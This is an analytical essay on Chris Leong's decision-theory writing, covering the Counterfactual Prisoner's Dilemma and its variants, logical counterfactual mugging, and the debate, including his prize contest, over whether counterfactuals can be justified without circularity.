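Leong conceded early in the exchange that paying in the dilemma does not commit anyone to paying in Counterfactual Mugging. He still thought the dilemma defeated the strongest objection to paying there, which is that only branches consistent with the agent's knowledge count. Later he told his critic, "you are correct". He explained that an agent may know she will act the same way in both cases without yet knowing what she will do. It then makes sense for her to treat Omega's prediction as depending on her act, so she has a selfish reason to pay.

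He also proposed a repair in which Omega asks for $100 after heads but $200 after tails. A consistent agent who would pay the $100 would no longer necessarily pay the $200. Leong suspected that she would have to consider whole policies.

He is right that the guarantee disappears, because an agent who never hands over more than $150 would pay after heads and refuse after tails. But most agents have no reason to set that limit when $10,000 is at stake either way. In this variant, always paying yields $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails, so an agent who sees her choices as linked has good reason to pay both times. An agent who sees no link still refuses both times. An evidential agent needs a correlation of just over two percentage points, instead of one, to pay $200. The variant weakens the correlation slightly, but far too little to defeat the objection.

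A larger asymmetry would help Leong's argument more. Suppose that after heads Omega rewarded an agent who would have refused on tails, and after tails it rewarded one who would have paid on heads. The best policy is to pay on heads and refuse on tails, which yields $9,900 after heads and $10,000 after tails. An agent who assumes only that her two choices match cannot find this policy, because she never considers acting differently on the two results. To find it, she has to consider her acts on both results together, which amounts to choosing a policy.

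*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* makes a similar argument about functional decision theory. It considers games in which an agent and her exact copy receive different roles only after the copy is made. According to the post, an agent who foresaw such a game would prefer updateless decision theory to the version of functional decision theory in its founding paper. According to a correction, the argument may not apply to the policy-based version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

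### Can she refuse now and be someone who would have paid?

Leong met a different challenge in the discussion under *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, a post about how much the standard problems leave unspecified. The challenge contrasted two intuitions. The first is that, before the toss, the best plan is to pay whatever happens. The second is that, once the agent knows the coin landed heads, she could refuse and still be someone who would have paid on tails. Omega would recognise this and give her $10,000, $100 more than she gets by always paying.

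Leong answered that an agent who committed to this combination in advance would receive $10,000 only half the time. If she instead waits to see the coin and then decides to refuse, he argued, she would also have refused after tails, so she gets nothing. The author asked why an agent must choose a policy at the start and keep to it. Leong thought one of them was confused and ended the discussion.

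The policy the author wanted does exist, and it pays $10,000 after heads. But any reason the agent has for adopting it would equally have led her to the reverse policy after tails. If she follows the rule "refuse on the side I see and pay on the other", she refuses whichever side comes up. Leong's answer is therefore sound, but it relies on a link between the two choices that his argument denies. He could say that an observer judging a way of deciding applies it to both results, while the agent takes her other choice as fixed. But an agent who knows what the observer knows can see the link too, which gives her the selfish reason to pay that Leong's first critic described.

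### A digit of pi

A logical version of Counterfactual Mugging replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent cannot work out, such as whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even. Omega tells her that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she was someone who would pay if it were even. Leong at first assumed that the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma could have no logical version, because the digit, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out differently.

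He changed his mind because in a deterministic universe the coin could not have landed the other way either. He still recognised a difference between the coin toss and the digit. The agent cannot rule out the other result of the toss because she lacks information, and both results are consistent with what she knows about the scenario. The only reason she cannot rule out an odd digit is that she lacks computing power, since no consistent world contains one.

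Leong did not think this difference mattered for Omega's prediction. As in his treatment of the hitchhiker, Omega can predict how the agent would respond to an input representing an impossible situation. Here it predicts what she would do if told "odd", whether or not the digit could be odd. With the prediction defined this way, always paying still yields $9,900 and never paying still yields nothing. Leong concluded that she should pay in the logical dilemma, and therefore in the logical mugging.

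The first conclusion is easier to accept than the second, because in the dilemma paying is better whether the digit is odd or even, so she doesn't need a probability for either. In the mugging she needs one, and it is hard to say how much mathematics she should disregard when she sets it. Demski raises this problem in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, using a bet on whether a large number is prime. An agent who uses every test she knows may discover the answer and refuse, while one who ignores too much mathematics may no longer understand the bet. He sees no clear line between using too much and ignoring too much.

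Demski also suggested replacing Omega with an opponent in a card game. Alice receives a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states how likely it is to be low. Showing a low card gives her the best result for that hand, but if she always does so, Bob knows that any hidden card is high, so her best strategy is never to show her card. A pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict could deal the cards, which would make the uncertainty logical. The game avoids the puzzle of how Omega evaluates an impossible situation, but Demski did not know whether the same could be done for Leong's dilemma.

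### The 2026 version

Leong came to think that he had made the original too much like Counterfactual Mugging to explain it well. In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* he changed the stakes and set out the order of events:

1. Omega tosses a coin.
2. It predicts what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope.
3. It explains the whole scenario to her, including the result of the toss.
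4. It asks her for $1.
5. She decides.
6. Omega opens the envelope. If the prediction is that she would have refused, it does $1 million of damage to her.

| Policy | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$1 | −$1 |
| Always refuse | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Pay on heads only | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
| Pay on tails only | $0 | −$1,000,001 |

The structure is the same, but refusing now saves $1 and always refusing costs $1 million. Leong compares refusal to pressing a button that saves the agent a trivial sum and destroys something valuable on the other branch. If she does not care about that branch, she will press the button and suffer the damage whichever result she sees.

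Leong argues against what he calls decision-theoretic consequentialism, which means no longer caring about branches that an observation rules out. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant made the same complaint in a comment on *Confusions About Arguments From Expected Utility Maximisation*. He called expected utility maximisation a mistake because every argument for it that he knew assumes that agents stop caring about such branches. Leong had read the comment years earlier, but revised his dilemma after an essay by Ihor Kendiukhov quoted it.

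One of those arguments concerns the independence axiom, which requires an agent who prefers A to B to also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. Someone who pays in Counterfactual Mugging appears to violate it. She would rather keep $100 than lose it, yet she prefers the gamble in which she loses it on tails, because that gamble also pays $10,000 on heads. But a commenter noted that the prize depends on whether she would pay, so C differs between the two gambles.

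Leong's dilemma supports only part of Garrabrant's position. It shows what an agent can lose by ignoring the other branch. But an agent who maximises expected utility over policies also pays the $1, so the dilemma gives her no reason to abandon expected utility. Garrabrant acknowledged that updateless decision theory uses expected utility, but he thought the standard arguments for expected utility become less convincing once an agent is updateless.

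A commenter objected that Leong had turned a bribe into extortion. The commenter attributed to Yudkowsky the view that agents should accept bribes, because this encourages more offers, but resist extortion, because paying encourages more of it. Leong agreed that the distinction mattered and added the conditions that nobody would ever find out, that the agent could not deter Omega, and that Omega would never do this again. The order of events also helps him, since Omega makes its demand whatever it predicts. Being disposed to refuse therefore cannot keep Omega away, although it could keep away a blackmailer who approaches only people likely to pay.

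Another commenter would refuse because the self who sees the other result does not exist, so that self's choices cannot lead to any punishment. Leong's first reply confused matters by placing the damage only in the nonexistent world, although on his own timeline Omega inflicts it in the real one. A third participant gave a better answer by pointing out that the prediction in the envelope is a real fact, and that the reasoning that leads the agent to refuse also led Omega to predict refusal. This is a good reason to pay, but it is the correlation argument from 2019, and it does not require the agent to care about her other self. The new stakes strengthen that argument, because a correlation of just over one in a million now justifies paying $1.

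Another commenter asked what the refined version should change for causal theorists who already accept that they lose to Omega. Leong asked which choice in Counterfactual Mugging the commenter had in mind, and the discussion ended there. Someone who refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging can say that she lost nothing in the actual world, but she cannot say this in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, where someone who would refuse after either result is worse off however the coin lands. However, a causal theorist who takes both of Newcomb's boxes has already accepted a worse result in the actual world, and an evidential theorist who sees the correlation pays. The dilemma is the biggest problem for someone in between, who takes one box because the predictor has anticipated her choice, but treats what she would do after heads and after tails as unrelated.

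## Whether counterfactuals can be explained without circularity

Leong first raised the question of what counterfactuals are for in *Counterfactuals are an Answer, Not a Question* in September 2019, three months before he published the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. By his own account, he struggled with it for about a year. His earlier posts dealt with how to construct counterfactuals but left open what to erase and which facts to hold fixed. If he knew what counterfactuals were supposed to do, he could check which way of constructing them did it.

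### The circle

He made progress by asking something more concrete: why don't agents construct crazy counterfactuals? Someone deciding whether to publish a post could suppose that the world would explode if she did. Leong's answer, in *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (June 2021), goes roughly as follows:

1. Unless David Lewis was right that all possible worlds really exist, counterfactuals are something people construct.
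2. People construct them because they are useful, not because they are pretty or funny.
3. Useful counterfactuals are ones whose users tend to do better than people who use different ones.
4. To say that their users do better, we have to imagine a range of possible worlds and compare how each kind of agent fares in them.
5. Those worlds are themselves counterfactual, so the standard for judging counterfactuals already relies on them.

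Leong imagines an agent who considers only two worlds possible: this one, and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We expect her to choose badly, but only because we picture her in the worlds that we consider possible. If she judges choices by her own two worlds, she will conclude that people who plan for those two are choosing optimally and that everyone else is making mistakes, except where their different beliefs about what is possible don't affect what they do.

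Experience can correct some of this. Leong mentions agents who learn to model their environment by acting and checking their predictions, and an agent who publishes her post will find that the world is still there. But every choice also depends on a prediction about what would happen if she acted differently, and she can't check that prediction.

Leong thinks the circularity is tolerable. He cites Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, which he reads as a defence of circular justification, and suggests that a circular justification may be no worse than ending at a claim with no justification. A LessWrong user called TAG later objected that nobody accepts every circular argument, so something else must make some of them acceptable, and that might provide all the justification. Leong replied that he had never said all circular arguments were valid, but this doesn't explain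 what makes some of them acceptable.

Leong compares his view to Kant's. Kant held that people interpret the world through basic concepts, such as causation, that they cannot avoid using. Leong agrees that we have to start reasoning within some frame, and he thinks possibility is part of ours. But Kant also thought we knew about space and time independently of experience, and Leong objects that experiments supporting Einstein's theory of relativity changed our minds about them. He is therefore willing to revise his starting assumptions in response to evidence.

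One commenter doubted that counterfactuals rest on a single basic concept. In the commenter's view, "What if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy?" has a loose meaning, like the word "chair", fixed by what helps people communicate. The commenter was happy to use such questions in conversation, but not to let them guide decisions. Leong agreed with nearly all of this, but thought the different uses probably grew out of the same intuitions. He suggested that humans have an inner simulator that can represent situations that aren't real, and that it is hard to describe the simulator without using it.

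Leong was certain that he understood counterfactuals much better than before, but he said he was struggling to see how to get a concrete theory from this understanding, or even to explain how it helped.

### Scoring decision theories

Leong saw a close parallel in Caspar Oesterheld's *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, which suggests that there may be no neutral way to measure which decision theory performs best. The problem may be "decision-theory complete", meaning that nobody can solve it without first settling which decision theory is right.

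Newcomb's problem illustrates the circularity, because two ways of scoring decision theories each depend on the view of counterfactuals they are supposed to test. Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually leave much richer, but he still calls two-boxing rational. Evidential decision theory scores higher if we measure the average winnings of people who follow each theory, while causal decision theory scores higher if we measure how much each person would have gained or lost by acting differently, with the boxes already filled.

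Oesterheld's point is narrower than Leong's because it matters only where the two measures disagree. The measures agree in most everyday decisions, and someone who plans for fountains of gold does badly on both.

### The prize

In *$1000 USD prize* (1 January 2022), Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on whether counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective, and $100 for the best short piece. Entrants could argue for or against the idea, work out its consequences for decision theory, review the literature or explain existing ideas more clearly. They had until 2 April, and Leong would judge the entries himself. He explained that he had little time for the topic, and that working on it alone was lonely and made good feedback hard to get.

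He also restated his argument. If counterfactuals are an unavoidable part of human thought, we can examine them only by using them. If they are a convention we could replace, we justify it by imagining ourselves with other conventions and in other circumstances, which uses counterfactuals twice.

In a footnote, Leong considered the reply that needing counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals is different from needing them to understand counterfactuals. He answered that someone without the concept could manipulate the right symbols but would not understand what she was doing. He added that even describing the procedure takes instructions like "if given string *s*, do *y*". This last point is unconvincing, because a machine can follow that instruction whenever it receives *s* without representing any case in which it doesn't receive *s*. Leong's argument for circularity is stronger for the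 justification of counterfactuals than for their meaning.

SebastianG submitted an entry that accepted the circularity and distinguished two types of counterfactual by the state of a person's causal model. The winner, announced on 5 April, was a contributor called tailcalled. Leong had said he would favour serious engagement with the idea over general quality, and in the thread he told tailcalled that he appreciated how the entry engaged with the topic. He said he had vaguely suspected that an argument of this kind might work and now had a more solid version to think about.

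### Does evolution break the circle?

The winning argument, from tailcalled's *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), is that we made up counterfactuals but not causality. The universe seems to have started highly ordered and become steadily more disordered. The laws of physics work in both directions of time, but hardly any disordered final states lead back to an ordered beginning. A universe generated backwards from its end, or picked at random from all the histories the laws allow, would therefore almost certainly look different from ours. On this view, causality is a real feature of the world, and counterfactuals are altered copies of the causal process that help us ask questions about it. Lewis instead analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals. If he was right, tailcalled's starting point, causality, already depends on counterfactuals.

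The next step concerns someone choosing between two programs for an AI. The programs behave identically, except that the second follows causal decision theory in some situations where the first does not. The second should do better, because causal decision theory picks the outputs with the best expected effects. This assumes unlimited computing power, a designer who cares only about consequences, and a program that affects the world only through its outputs. tailcalled says that none of these assumptions is realistic. For example, if the code were on a public website, a predictor could read it and set up a Newcomb problem.

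Evolution then takes the designer's place. It produces organisms with slightly different DNA, and the ones that reason causally leave more descendants. This is meant to replace the claim "agents do better if they reason causally" with a historical fact about which agents became common.

Martín Soto objected that deciding whether one program outperforms another is already decision-theory complete. He is right about the designer, who has to compare what would happen with each program. The evolutionary version avoids the objection, since organisms lived or died without anybody comparing them. However, that version explains why people reason as they do without showing that they should. tailcalled adds that we face the same physical laws as our ancestors, which is a good reason to expect this way of reasoning to keep working. But to recommend it on that basis, we have to compare keeping it with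 giving it up. tailcalled concedes that Leong's circularity perhaps "sneaks back a bit" when we say that organisms spread *because* they reasoned causally.

A bigger problem for Leong's purposes is that our ancestors never met a perfect predictor, and the argument about the designer rules predictors out by assumption. Selection can explain why nobody expects a blog post to blow up the world, but it gives little guidance on what to hold fixed in Newcomb's problem. Leong told tailcalled that he believed both that counterfactuals make sense only from within and that they are grounded in evolution, so he did not regard evolution as a rival explanation.

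tailcalled had a more promising idea in the prize thread, after trying to invent a false causal story that fitted all the evidence. One could claim that a dropped ball fell here but would not have fallen anywhere else. No observation refutes this, but someone who reasoned this way throughout would need an account as complicated as the universe's entire history. We can therefore reject crazy counterfactuals for their complexity without asking whose users would do better, which bypasses the third step of Leong's argument.

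Someone could still ask why simpler accounts deserve more trust. That is a problem for all knowledge, and another participant, Gordon Seidoh Worley, thought the circularity Leong saw in explaining counterfactuals was just one instance of it. Leong felt it was more than that, because counterfactuals appear everywhere in our thinking and our understanding of chairs, for example, doesn't seem circular in the same way. Simplicity also can't settle the dispute between causal and functional decision theory, because supporters of both accept the same physics.

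### Pearl's models and Taylor's alternatives

Zack M. Davis thought that Judea Pearl had already solved the problem. An agent can learn from observation how variables such as rain, sprinklers and wet pavements are related, represent the causes as a graph, and calculate what would follow from changing one of them. Leong answered that Pearl's approach belongs to causal decision theory, which most people on LessWrong reject because of Newcomb's problem. He also wondered whether variables themselves depend on counterfactuals, as "the number of apples we would find if we counted them" does when nobody actually counts.

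Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, replied that he had given a talk on using causal graphs to solve Newcomb-like problems, and that Spohn had published something similar in 2012. This weakens Leong's first answer but doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide to include an arrow from the agent's disposition to the prediction, and to vary the disposition instead of the act.

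Another entrant, Darmani, tried to avoid the circularity by showing how to compute a counterfactual. In his example, switching the sprinkler off leaves the grass wet half the time. To find out what would have happened on a day when the sprinkler was on, he writes a program that computes two versions of the day from the same random inputs, one as it happened and one with the sprinkler forced off. He runs it many times and keeps only the runs where the sprinkler came on in the first version. In all of those runs, the grass is dry in the second version. Leong asked whether the idea of intervening already assumes that we could either intervene or not. The program can run without that assumption, but a person would still need a reason to care about the version with the sprinkler forced off.

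Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, distinguished how the mind imagines alternatives from which ones people should use when making decisions, and left the second question to decision theory. He thought that one-boxers and two-boxers imagine alternatives in the same way, so their disagreement reveals nothing deep about the nature of counterfactuals. Leong replied that his research could be useful without a clean separation between the two questions. He wanted to understand how the mind imagines alternatives to learn how to reason well with them, and said that decision theory was in the background even when he didn't mention it. Byrnes's distinction is still useful, because the mind can picture the predictor's box as full or empty, and Newcomb's problem is about which picture should guide the choice.

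In 2020, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed two alternatives to logical counterfactuals, which she later summarised in the comments on *$1000 USD prize*. The first is that counterfactuals don't exist. The second is that an agent's choice of policy should affect what it expects its own source code to be. If the agent considers taking $5 instead of $10, it imagines discovering that its program takes $5. This is close to Leong's raw counterfactuals, which also replace the agent instead of making it act contrary to its program.

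Leong thought the second alternative was promising and had become more open to the first. He was also keener on thinking in terms of policies, mainly because of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. But he said that justifying Taylor's approach would mean asking what counterfactuals are and why we want them, which would bring back the circularity. This objection also applies equally to his own approach, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

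Taylor also argued that science requires something like choice. If one theory is that all swans are white and another is that a certain lake has black ones, the difference between them is what someone would see if she chose to look there. Leong took this as further evidence that counterfactuals are basic, though he thought the example required only a hypothetical experiment, not an agent free to perform it. Taylor later called the essay in which she developed this view "somewhat underspecified or problematic in places".

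### Two attempts to move on

Leong returned to the problem in July 2022 with *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, after a call with Stephen Casper. Casper had argued that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run. He imagined an agent outside the universe who uses causal decision theory to choose a program for an agent inside it, and concluded that the outside agent should choose functional decision theory.

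This looks self-defeating, because if causal decision theory is mistaken, we seem to have no reason to trust its recommendation. Leong's answer was reflective equilibrium, the process of revising principles and judgements against each other until they fit. We have to start reasoning from somewhere, and the framework we start with can lead us to a better one. He called this a plausible way to handle circular reasoning, though not necessarily the best, and was glad to have a concrete example to work on.

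Casper's conclusion seems to contradict tailcalled's, since both begin with a causal designer but end with different theories. They differ because tailcalled assumes nothing responds to the code except through its outputs, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds to the code itself. Casper's designer also chooses a program before the predictor acts, so she can count a full box as an effect of her choice. A causal agent already standing in front of the boxes cannot count it as an effect of hers, but she could reach an equilibrium of her own by deciding that the predictor rewards irrational people, as Schwarz in effect does.

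In August, Leong argued in *Counterfactuals are Confusing because of an Ontological Shift* that much of the confusion comes from trying to preserve our values when our picture of reality changes. We ordinarily think of our options as things we could really do, and of the best choice as the best of these. If the universe is deterministic, only one of them was ever possible. We then have to find something in the new picture that can roughly replace the old notion, and there is no reason to expect a neat match.

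Causal decision theory uses what Leong had earlier called decision counterfactuals, which change only the act. Taylor had illustrated an odd consequence of this with a demon that would destroy the universe if anything broke the laws of physics. Nothing ever breaks them, so the demon should make no difference. But when a causal agent imagines acting differently, she imagines a violation, so she should expect the demon to destroy the universe in that case.

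Leong identified two demands that conflict in Newcomb's problem. To compare the options fairly, we want the past to be the same in both. We also want each imagined world to be consistent, so that the prediction matches the act, the box matches the prediction, and each moment follows from the one before. Keeping the past fixed breaks this consistency, but if we change the past to restore it, one agent faces a full box and the other an empty one, and it's no longer clear that we are comparing two answers to the same decision.

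This made him less confident about one-boxing. He had thought he could establish it by showing that it didn't require backwards causation, but now saw that he also had to explain why consistency matters more than comparability. He had been inclined to say that the consistency conditions define the problem, but he thought this made counterfactuals a matter of social convention, which could describe what people do but not what they should do.

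TAG objected that counterfactuals require only probability, not free will, and that people with limited knowledge can always assign probabilities to different outcomes. But this doesn't help once the agent knows what she will do. Another commenter saw no obvious reason for a theory of decisions unless agents can really choose. Leong replied that counterfactuals are useful stories, and that they aren't arbitrary because evolution shaped the instincts behind them. He hoped that studying how those instincts arose would show how best to reconcile the wish for a fair comparison with the wish for a consistent world. But evolution presumably produced both wishes, so knowing their origin would not by itself tell him which to give up.
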